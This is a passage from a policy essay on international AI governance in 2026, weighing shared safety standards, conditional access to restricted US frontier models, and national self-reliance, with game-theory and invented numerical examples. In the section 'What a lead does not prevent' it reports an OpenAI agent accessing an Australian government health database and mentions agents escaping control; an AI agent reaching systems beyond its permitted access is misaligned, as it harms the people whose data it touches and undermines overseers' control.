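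A country can protect itself by keeping a second supplier, and Chinese open-weight models are the obvious candidates. But the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own organisations' use of them. If it asked its allies to do the same, the University of Surrey points out, one government would control both an ally's main supply and its fallback.

These governments lack assurance that access, once granted, will last. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what anyone excluded can do about it. A negotiator could turn these questions into demands for published criteria, a notice period, written reasons and a route of appeal. Companies can promise only part of this. Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their services, but a lawsuit does not keep a service running while the court decides.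 Anthropic disagreed with the June order and complied with it the same day. Export lawyers doubted whether the Commerce Department could control a service that customers use remotely, but the models stayed off.

The dependence argument can also count against access, because access that the United States can revoke makes dependence worse. If Washington had granted Britain its exemption in June, British firms would have kept building Fable 5 into their systems and had more to lose the next time access was withdrawn. The argument therefore supports putting access first only if the United States would accept real limits on its power to withdraw a model. Lutnick's letter keeps that power, so there is little reason to expect such limits. A government that reads the letter pessimistically will look to its own model programme instead.

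### Capability before rules

Most countries were never going to receive Mythos. India is the only developing country on the Financial Times list, and no country on it is in Africa or Latin America. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) cite a UN agency's finding that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs. They also count 118 countries that existing international AI governance initiatives leave out. A government in this position might reasonably ask why it should help write rules for a technology it can neither build nor inspect.

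UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised this complaint in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Tanner and colleagues, he called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. The General Assembly created the dialogue in August 2025 as a forum for exchange. It meets for two days a year, has no power to negotiate treaties and receives no new money from the UN's regular budget. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first session, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

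The UN's consultations before the session, in which only governments ranked capacity-building first, support the same conclusion. Many officials evidently do not share the priorities of safety researchers and think their country's most urgent problem with AI is that it has too little of it.

But the ranking does not show that governments would reject safety rules until they get capability. The consultation form, which the OECD (2026) also completed, asked respondents to choose up to four of seven themes. If the ranking comes from this question, as it seems to, governments could choose both capacity-building and safety, and many may have.

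The ranking also doesn't show a demand for frontier models, which were not among the seven themes. The UN's description of the capacity theme covers high-performance computing and skills as well as access to AI applications, so a ministry that wanted a training course for its civil servants would have chosen the same theme as one that wanted Mythos. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group, so the governments' ranking rests on a minority of the submissions.

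The dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary afterwards that supports the broader reading. They found emerging agreement that countries should build "capacity, not access alone", as quoted in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Camelli and de Mooij had proposed something similar in January: regional computing hubs, shared computing time, datasets in more languages, and a voluntary trust fund. Their roadmap also included a common framework for testing frontier models, so that neither capacity building nor testing would have to wait for the other.

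China has built its diplomacy around the same demand. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. The United States skipped the summit's leaders' session. The 29 signatories joined at the 2026 conference in Shanghai, where China's economic planning agency also released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

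It is unclear what members will get. Anyone can already download Chinese open-weight models without joining, so the organisation will have to offer computers, training or money to make membership worthwhile. China also has to compete with the United States for this audience. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on "AI opportunity" at a Washington summit on technology supply chains.

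The titles of the main international AI summits have moved in the same direction. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in the series in a developing country. Hosts choose titles they expect their guests to like, although the titles are not commitments to share anything.

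Rich allies and developing countries can both say that access should come first, but an offer that satisfied the allies could leave developing countries worse off. If Washington gave Mythos to a group of trusted allies, Estonia would have what it asked for, but Kenya would have nothing and would have to deal with neighbours and criminals while more people were using a powerful hacking tool. Chatham House expects talk of such a group to increase fears of a gap in capability and cybersecurity between countries with access and those without.

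### Misuse and theft

The main objection to wider access is that every new user gives attackers another way to reach the model. If each approved organisation has an independent 1 percent chance per year of an intruder taking over its account, then with 50 organisations, roughly Glasswing's size in April, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. With 200, its size in June, it is about 87 percent. The 1 percent is invented, but the risk will grow with the number of users unless the newcomers are much more careful than the first group.

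A developer can close a hijacked account, but it cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. Organisations that use Mythos over the internet never hold its weights, so giving more of them access raises the risk of hijacked accounts much more than the risk of stolen weights. The risk of theft would rise sharply if governments ran the model on their own machines, which a government worried about a kill switch has good reason to request. Internet access is therefore the safest form, but it does the least to end dependence.

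Anthropic tries to limit misuse by attaching conditions to access. Its upper tiers require background checks and company-controlled devices, and cap the number of approved users at 75 or 25. By default, it also keeps customers' data for 30 days to watch for misuse. This is a serious condition for a foreign government, whose requests may contain the code of a national payment system and the flaws Mythos has found in it. Anthropic would hold this information for a month, and it has promised to report malicious activity to Washington.

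Supporters of access reply that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the June order on these grounds, noting that Kimi K2.7 remained freely available. The argument is persuasive for Fable 5, given how little the Amazon technique had revealed. It doesn't extend to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Foreign banks wouldn't urgently need Mythos if freely available models were nearly as good, and the further behind those models are, the more attackers would also gain from access to it.

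The defenders' argument applies to rivals as well as friends. A bank in Shanghai, like one in Frankfurt, has private code full of undiscovered flaws, and its failure would also hurt people far away. Yet few supporters of access would have granted the think tank's request in Singapore, because the Chinese state might have used Mythos for attack. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use it to attack American adversaries. A European intelligence service could do the same with a model that its government had obtained for defence. Need alone can't determine who should have the model, so supporters of access also have to say what a recipient must promise and how anyone would know if it broke that promise.

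## The case for trading access for safety commitments

Under this proposal, a government that controls restricted models other countries want would let foreign states use them only while those states kept agreed control standards. The trade might persuade countries to accept burdensome rules they would otherwise have little reason to adopt, such as holding back their strongest model for six months. It might also protect the supplier against misuse, which it could do little to prevent if it granted access without conditions.

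The access-for-safety trade closest to practice is the "trusted partners" formula from the G7 summit of June 2026, which Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes as an exemption for states or companies that accept American conditions on use and oversight. Researchers have proposed more ambitious trades. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify whole countries. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a US-led alliance that regulates its own developers, shares the gains and keeps dangerous technology from outsiders. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists what leading states could share and what they might ask for in return. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes opening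 the American market to any model, including Chinese ones, that passes neutral tests.

| Proposal | What a participant gets | What it gives | Who judges | On breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted partners, as Al Majalla describes them | Use of restricted US models | Acceptance of conditions on use and oversight | The United States | Nothing published; presumably the exemption ends |
| Certified countries (Trager and colleagues) | Trade in AI products, and possibly in chips and models | National licensing that meets international standards | An International AI Organization | Loss of the certificate, then import and export bans by members |
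| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Chips, model access, technical help or cash | Safety regulation at home and controls on supply to outsiders | Expert inspectors and fellow members | Expulsion, and a cut-off from chips and frontier models |
| Benefit sharing (Dennis and colleagues) | Computing power, model access or money | Participation in safety agreements | Left open | Left open; benefits would depend on compliance |
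| Certified models (MacCarthy) | Customers in the other country's market | Models that pass tests for serious risks | Authorised auditors | Hosting platforms refuse the model |

### What the allies have to sell

According to The National (2026), European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told leaders and company heads at a working lunch in Evian that sharing the best models was in their "mutual interest". She argued that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and that their financial systems are connected, but she didn't say what Europe would offer Washington in return. The summit ended with a joint statement asking finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess the effects of frontier models. The leaders were still only discussing the access scheme, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

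If Washington had set terms, they would probably have covered who may log in to the American model, what partners may do with the flaws they find, and what they must report. Such terms would reduce misuse of that model. They would not require France to test the models of Mistral, its leading developer, or require anyone to secure their own model weights. Trager and colleagues, like O'Keefe, ask for this larger commitment, which is much closer to a control standard.

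Many of the countries that most want access to frontier models have few meaningful safety commitments to offer in return. Estonia, for example, has no frontier developers, so a promise to regulate them would require nothing of it. A promise from China would be far more valuable, but a US administration that had just cut off British hospitals was not going to sell Mythos to Beijing.

Some allies can offer valuable help in keeping technology from others. O'Keefe points out that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that advanced chips require. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom hold other important parts of the supply chain. The United States needs these countries' governments to make its chip restrictions work, so it has a reason to offer them something in return. But the trade would secure help with export controls, which a country could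 provide without testing any models.

### Certifying countries

Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a country earns its certificate by licensing large data centres, frontier models and the firms that train them. The data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed firms. Licensing might start, for example, at 10²⁴ calculations for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. South Korea's threshold for models is a hundred times higher.

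National regulators would inspect the companies, and the new organisation would inspect the regulators. This arrangement is meant to protect trade secrets. Some states are believed to have obtained technical secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and a developer would not want foreign inspectors to see its training methods. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms directly.

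Members would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from any country that lacked or lost a certificate, and could also refuse to sell it chips and models. Enforcing such bans usually costs a country some business, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would risk its own certificate. They concede that the system could collapse if one of a few key markets left. The United States is the obvious candidate to leave, given how firmly the White House ruled out global governance in September.

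Trager and colleagues base their evidence that exclusion works partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' rules against money laundering and publicly lists the weak ones. In 2022, 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. This is good evidence that outside review can change laws, but much weaker evidence about its effect on money laundering, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure. They also cite Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. Some of that difference may arise because governments accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep.

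The import ban would be hard to enforce because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a downloaded model to write the software in a washing machine. A bigger problem for a government that wants Mythos is that the certificate would not entitle it to any model. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for receiving advanced AI technology, but not sufficient, so Washington could still refuse a country that adopted every standard and passed the audit.

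### Payments that the supplier can stop

Under O'Keefe's proposed alliance, the states that gain most from frontier AI would have to share the benefits with other members, especially those in the developing world. Recipients would help decide what they received, choosing from subsidised use of frontier models, help with adapting them, reserved computing power, training or cash. In return, every member would write common safety standards into its own law and help stop non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk models.

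He warns that a badly designed scheme would let a recipient break the agreement and keep the benefits, such as chips or a copy of a model's weights. A supplier that wants to be able to punish a breach will therefore offer access only over the internet, which gives the least protection to a recipient that fears an arbitrary cut-off.

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, worry more about the supplier. A leading state could break its promise, which might leave a country that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than before it received them. They say such schemes will probably need commitment and accountability mechanisms, but they do not design any.

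It also gives reasons to doubt that model access is the right thing to offer poor countries. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT's $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access. A government whose hospitals lack steady electricity has little reason to accept costly regulation in exchange for access to Mythos. It might accept the same regulation in exchange for power lines, or for a share of AI companies' profits, which it could spend as it liked.

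MacCarthy's plan would reward developers with access to customers. A neutral body would write standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test models against them. American platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, would host a foreign open-weight model only if it had passed. Chinese developers whose models did not pass could lose customers. Airbnb and the coding company Cursor use Chinese models, and MacCarthy quotes an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models.

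This trade is attractive because nobody has to hand over a restricted model. It also fits the narrow talks that MacCarthy and Schonander want, since MacCarthy would begin with an exchange of information and leave certification for later. But he describes the certificates that platforms would check as American, and Beijing could reasonably question the neutrality of the body behind them. An American user could also download a rejected model from a Chinese site, although a large company with lawyers probably wouldn't.

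### When sharing knowledge stops a race

Any of these trades will fail if one side does better by cheating. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to work out when two competing states would keep a bargain that no higher authority enforces.

In the model, one state leads in AI knowledge and the other trails by G discoveries. Each period has three steps.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
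2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. Every accident costs both states λ, whichever of them caused it.
3. The state that is ahead decides how many of its extra discoveries to share.

In every period, a discovery is worth α/2 to each state if both have it, and α to the leader if only the leader has it. Each new discovery at the frontier has probability θ of producing "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later period, and the other state loses κ.

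Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery and wins. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and both states go back to acting alone, which usually means a race. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, the leader is certain to win, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

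Whether both states prefer this trade to racing depends largely on the size of the leader's lead and on α, the value of an ordinary discovery. If α is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If α is higher, the laggard would keep racing however far behind it was. A leader with a very large lead will then offer access to stop it only if the laggard's accidents would do enough harm. With a small lead, the leader is eager to offer access, but the laggard would rather try to win.

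In such cases a deal may be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. They find it occurs when discoveries are frequent, α is moderate, any single discovery is unlikely to end the race, and the stakes, τ + κ, are high. If α is too high, there will be no deal, whatever the size of the gap.

In one case that Stafford and Trager compute, winning adds 1 per period to a state's payoff and losing subtracts 4. Both states cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing. When losing subtracts only 1, the states don't cooperate at any gap, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier.

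The bargain can work even when monitoring is poor. Stafford and Trager consider one version of their model in which the laggard can do research secretly and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries. Some deals hold in both. For example, secret research isn't worthwhile if the end of the race is far away or accidents are very harmful.

Paying the laggard in money is often less stable than sharing knowledge. As the leader pulls ahead, the laggard's threat to resume the race weakens, and the leader pays less or stops paying. A laggard that sees this coming may never agree. Sharing knowledge avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat. In a footnote to their discussion of money, Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could instead let the laggard use its technology without explaining how it works. They don't model this kind of access, but it looks more like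 money than like knowledge. A bank that uses Mythos over the internet learns about its own code but very little about how to build such a model, though a rival developer could learn more by training its own model on the answers. So the paper's hopeful result about sharing knowledge does not apply to the trusted-partners formula.

The model also fits some countries much better than others. Estonia is too far behind to threaten a race, so in the model the United States would have no reason to trade access for its restraint. China may be close enough, but it would have to stop its frontier research and let the United States win, and no American proposal at the G7 or in the US-China dialogue has come close to asking for that. Sharing with a rival could also bring about the risky use that the deal was supposed to prevent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a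 laggard that is not very capable avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, and sharing could help it catch up.

### The price of an unreliable supplier

After June 2026, an American ally had to worry about losing access even if it kept every promise. An example with invented numbers, separate from Stafford and Trager's model, shows how that worry affects a bargain.

Suppose that access to a frontier model is worth *a* per year to a country, and that the country values each year's benefits at a fraction δ of the previous year's. Let *q* be the chance that access survives into each next year, provided the country keeps its commitments. The first year is then worth *a*, the second *a*δ*q*, the third *a*(δ*q*)², and so on. The total is

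*a* / (1 − δ*q*).

With *a* = 10 and δ = 0.9, access is worth about 69 if *q* is 0.95, but only about 22 if *q* is 0.6. Suppose the country could instead refuse the safety commitments and race to build its own models, and racing is worth 40. It will accept the deal only if 10 / (1 − 0.9*q*) is more than 40, which requires *q* to be above about 0.83.

A supplier can compensate for being unreliable, but it has to offer much more access. To match the 40 from racing, a supplier with a *q* of 0.95 has to provide access worth 5.8 a year, while one with a *q* of 0.6 has to provide 18.4, more than three times as much.

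Unreliability also weakens the threat of losing access, which is supposed to enforce the deal. If the country breaks its commitments in the first year and the supplier cuts it off, the country loses the value of all the later years, which is about 59 when *q* is 0.95 and about 12 when *q* is 0.6. A country that could gain 20 by cheating would therefore cheat only the unreliable supplier, because it expects to lose that supplier's access before long anyway.

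One episode isn't enough to estimate *q* for the United States. Washington imposed the June order without warning and lifted it within three weeks, and an ally could reasonably give weight to either fact. But the threshold in the example allows for a one-in-six chance of losing access every year, which is already a high risk for a hospital or a payment system. If allies think the risk is even higher, the United States would do better to become more predictable than to offer more models. A notice period and published criteria would help. O'Keefe suggests that allies who coordinate export controls may want "procedures that check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", and model access would also benefit from such procedures.

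The bargain also gets worse for the recipient over time. A country that stops training its own models loses engineers and experience, so the value of returning to the race falls. If that value falls from 40 to 20, the country will stay in the deal as long as *q* is above about 0.56. The supplier can then treat the country much worse without causing it to leave.

### Leverage over allies

Critics of conditional access object to the power it gives the supplier. Al Majalla argues that the trusted-partners formula gives the United States new leverage over its allies, because Washington decides who may use the models, in which fields and on what terms. One ally might get broad access and another very little. Dennis and colleagues name coercion as one of the main challenges for benefit sharing in general. They note that a supplier could keep a country dependent by, for example, banning it from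 developing competing models or requiring it to use the supplier's cloud services.

American policy on chips suggests the worry is realistic. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip exports to many of them. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies, and cited the NATO members Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania. The Carnegie Endowment supported keeping tiers in some form and recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". Another think tank, CNAS (2025), wanted data-centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to include safeguards so that neither country overtook the American lead in computing power. Such safeguards protect the supplier's position and would apply even if the Gulf data centres were perfectly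 secure.

Supporters of a trade can rightly answer that access will enforce safety commitments only if the supplier can withdraw it. But a supplier with that power can cut off an ally over a tax on American technology companies as well as over a failed security audit. If it gives no detailed reasons, as in June, the ally can't show which was the cause.

An independent judge would make that kind of abuse easier to spot. Trager and colleagues and MacCarthy would both have someone other than the supplier judge compliance, and Al Majalla reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in Evian for an international forum to test models. But Washington would have to accept an outside finding that a partner had complied, and keep supplying a model even when its own security officials wanted to stop. The administration seems unlikely to agree to this, since it refused its G7 allies an exemption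 in June.

An ally may be better protected if it can leave the deal, just as the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model relies on its threat to resume the race. The EU plans to build "AI gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train advanced models. These could get Europe better terms from Washington even if the models trained there were worse than American ones. But as Al Majalla points out, the gigafactories will still need advanced chips, most likely from American companies such as Nvidia or from vulnerable supply chains in Asia. The United States could therefore restrict chips as well as models.

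## The case against relying on either

A government can also rely on neither shared standards nor access to another country's models. American officials who favor this approach argue that the United States is ahead, and that staying ahead will protect Americans better than an agreement would. Officials in countries without frontier developers expect little influence over standards and no control over access, so they would rather build their own models.

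### Staying ahead

Two days before his September summit with Xi, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and would watch the technology through its own Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

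These statements have a serious argument behind them. If China had much stronger models than the United States, it could find flaws in American networks faster than Americans could repair them, and it would have little reason to keep an agreement that nobody could punish it for breaking. Bessent seems to have meant something like this when he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (quoted in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). A lead protects the United States even if every other government lies, because American developers meet each new kind of attack in their own laboratories first, which gives defenders some time to prepare. Trump went further in September, saying that winning the race would itself help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

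The objection to agreements from this position is that they constrain only the countries that keep them. If both powers promise to hold back their strongest models for six months and only the United States does so, it loses six months of its lead. Anyone who doubts that Washington could detect the cheating has good reason to refuse such a deal. The objection is much weaker for safety tests that each country would run for its own protection anyway.

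The administration's claim that domestic law is enough fits poorly with Trump's claim that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, which ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) recounts. If safety rules slow a country down, a domestic rule slows the United States as much as the same rule in an agreement would, but it doesn't slow China because it binds only companies within American reach. If some rules are light enough for the United States to adopt alone, it loses little by encouraging China to adopt them too.

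There is also little federal law so far, since the June executive order is voluntary for developers. Reports of Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November leave it unclear what kind of rule he objects to. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust". He could still favour strict American law if he opposes only globalist regulation, but probably not if he opposes robust regulation, which would leave him only the lead to depend on.

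In practice the administration does not rely on the lead alone. In the same speech, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Ten days earlier, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) had reported a softer tone. Bessent said that week that the United States and China had to work together to reduce risks while competing, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. The administration rejects a globalist scheme and binding global rules, but it has agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with Beijing.

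### Why neither power would accept enforceable limits

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that the United States has no incentive to let an international agreement constrain its AI companies, since it can regulate them at home if it chooses. They say China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

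Both countries also fear delay because they are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). If the first to build it gained an advantage no rival could match, a country that paused and lost the race could never catch up. The paper notes that political leaders use this reasoning against calls for a moratorium. Other countries will offer little resistance, according to the paper, because middle powers worried about their access to frontier technology no longer want strict rules. On this account, a durable system will probably come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse for leaders than coordinating.

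The American half of this diagnosis seems misleadingly incomplete. Governments sign arms treaties mainly to constrain other governments. Washington can regulate OpenAI by statute but not a laboratory in Beijing, so it has something to gain from an international limit. It can count on that gain only if it can check that China complies, and China refuses the checks. The deadlock therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors can verify a limit without seeing the model weights. That question is partly technical and might have a better answer in a few years.

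The diagnosis is also specifically about enforceable limits. It appeared in March 2026, six months before Washington and Beijing agreed to the incident channel. The channel doesn't refute it, because neither government has to enforce anything to send or receive a warning. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but that Trump and Xi did not need one and only had to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

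### What a lead does not prevent

On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the disclosure only briefly. Accessing a database is less serious than damaging one, but this was an actual failure across a border, and it is unclear whether the July incidents were. The agent came from a leading developer in the United States, the leading country in AI. American leadership did not help Australia here, and it may have made an American agent the more likely cause, since whoever builds the most capable agents will usually be the first to lose control of them.

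An accident in China could reach the United States in the same way. Suppose that in a given year American laboratories have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that harms Americans, and Chinese laboratories have a 5 percent chance, independently. The combined risk to Americans is about 7 percent. If strict American law halves the American laboratories' risk, the total falls to about 6 percent. If Chinese laboratories halve theirs as well, it falls to about 3.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and if the two countries' risks were reversed, American law would account for most of the reduction. In either case, the lead affects the total only if it changes one of the risks.

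A longer American lead could change the figures in either direction. A leader that feels secure can test its models for longer. But a rival that is falling behind may skip tests to catch up, and then a longer lead would make the Chinese figure worse. Dario Amodei supports the lead about as strongly as anyone outside government and wants to keep the chip restrictions that slow China. But in the same September essay he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

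To defeat the case for cooperation, supporters of the lead would have to show either that American laboratories create most of the danger to Americans, so that domestic law can deal with it, or that a longer lead makes foreign laboratories safer. In its statements from September to November, the administration asserted that winning helps but did not explain how it would stop an accident in a foreign laboratory. The lead offers much better protection against a deliberate Chinese attack than against such an accident, and an agreement on testing would leave that protection in place.

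### Building at home

For countries that don't lead in AI, the June order was a strong argument for self-reliance. A government that had spent two years negotiating a testing standard with Washington would have lost access to Fable 5 on the same Friday as one that had refused to negotiate.

Supporters of self-reliance add that standards talks offer no compensating influence. The EU has tried harder than anyone to gain influence through regulation with its AI Act, but Chatham House reports that the rest of the world has not followed. Critics say Europe regulates an industry in which it has too little at stake. Other governments have mostly moved away from hard regulation, or towards bilateral deals with Washington or Beijing.

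Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that hosts of international meetings gain power by deciding who meets and which drafts they discuss. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the UN, the African Union and the G20, and found that these bodies were converging on similar priorities without anyone forcing them to. The OECD's AI principles, a non-binding text in 2019, had been endorsed by the G20 as a baseline by 2024. This is good evidence that a weak forum can shape vocabulary and national strategies, but it tells us little about frontier models, because the shared priorities are mostly matters such as data protection, workforce adaptation and health, and hosting meetings would not have kept Mythos running in June.

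Government programmes differ widely in ambition. The European Commission's technological sovereignty package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, to expand European computing capacity, and a successor to the EU's Chips Act. The Commission also wants to mobilise €20 billion for its planned gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million to build national capability. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads Latam-GPT, a model for Latin American languages and culture that it launched in February 2026 with a budget of about $550,000.

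These sums are small next to what the leading companies spend. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. At that rate, they spend Latam-GPT's whole budget in about half a minute, Britain's £500 million in about half a day, and the EU's €20 billion in a little over two weeks. The comparison exaggerates the price of reaching the frontier, since most of those data centres serve customers and a follower can copy published methods. The same paper quotes Sam Altman's projection that a single future training run could need $100 billion in capital. He was raising money at the time and had reason to name a large number, but even a tenth of it would be half the EU's gigafactory budget.

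None of these programmes had produced a frontier model by late 2026, though Latam-GPT was not intended to be one. Its developers started from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that the American company Meta released in 2024, and trained the first version on Amazon's cloud. A regional model can therefore handle a country's languages better and still depend on an American base model and American cloud computing.

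### What a home-built model would protect

Whether any of this is worth the money depends on which uses of AI a country fears losing. A hospital that uses Fable 5 to summarise patients' records needs a replacement that can do the job tolerably the morning after it loses access. A bank that wants to find its own security flaws before attackers do needs a model about as good as the attackers' model. An older model run within the country can meet the hospital's need but not the bank's.

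| What the country has | If Washington cuts off hosted models | If Washington also stops chip sales and cloud rental | Use to a bank racing attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An open-weight model on a rented American cloud | Keeps working | Stops until the country finds other computers | Only if the model is near the frontier |
| An open-weight model on chips the country owns | Keeps working | Keeps working as the chips age | Only if the model is near the frontier |
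| A frontier model trained at home on imported chips | Keeps working | Keeps working, but later models fall behind | High |
| A frontier model trained at home on home-made chips | Keeps working | Keeps working | High |

No country is fully self-reliant in AI, if self-reliance means controlling every layer of the supply chain. Even the United States depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make its most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on Dutch machines. A poorer country would be foolish to make that kind of self-reliance its goal.

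Dependence on foreign chips is milder than dependence on a foreign service. Suppose a country replaces a fifth of its AI chips each year. If Washington blocks further sales, the country still has 80 percent of its computing power after one year and 60 percent after two. If Washington blocks a hosted model, the country loses it the same day. Owning the hardware gives a country time to negotiate or find another supplier, which may be all a ministry needs. Renting does not provide this time, as Chinese companies learned in November when the United States restricted their use of chips in overseas data centres.

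At a supply-chain summit in Washington on 25 June, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg argued against trying to build every layer of the supply chain within national borders. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). His economic point is sound, because most countries would waste a great deal of money by duplicating the whole chain. But his timing was bad, because every foreign national was still barred from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that day.

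By sharing the cost, as Canada proposes to do with like-minded partners, a group of middle powers might afford a model that none of them could afford alone. The group would then have to decide which members could use the model, who held the weights, how well each member had to guard them, and what happened to a member that misbehaved. These are the same questions about access and standards that the group was trying to escape, although they might be easier to settle without a dominant member.

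Success would also create new risks for everyone else. Each additional frontier developer is another place from which an AI agent can escape or a thief can steal model weights. In a separate report on defence investment and the AI race, Chatham House (2026) expects a more fragmented technology landscape to make both physical attacks and cyberattacks easier. Some of the governments building their own capability appear to recognise these risks. In September, Canada and Germany were among twenty countries, not including the United States, that called for a global AI oversight body (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*).

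Self-reliance would defeat the case for cooperation only if a country could show that its own model was good enough to defend its banks and networks, that it could keep the model up to date during a chip embargo, and that it would be safe from accidents in other countries. The programmes of 2026 come nowhere near meeting the first condition, and no amount of domestic spending would meet the third. They could achieve the much easier aim of keeping hospitals and ministries running when a supplier withdraws, and a government can work towards that while it negotiates over both standards and access.

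## Can safety methods be shared with a rival without sharing capability?

Better safety methods in a foreign laboratory might prevent an accident there, which domestic spending cannot do. MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese engineers to exchange such methods. For the United States, the plan makes sense only if the methods don't also help China build stronger models. The United States faced a similar problem in the early 1960s, when it had to decide whether to tell the Soviet Union about the lock it had for its nuclear bombs.

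### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. It guards against terrorists who steal a bomb, officers who act without orders, and allied troops who host American weapons and might use them for their own purposes. A PAL on a Soviet warhead would also protect Americans, the most likely victims of an unauthorised Soviet launch.

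In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

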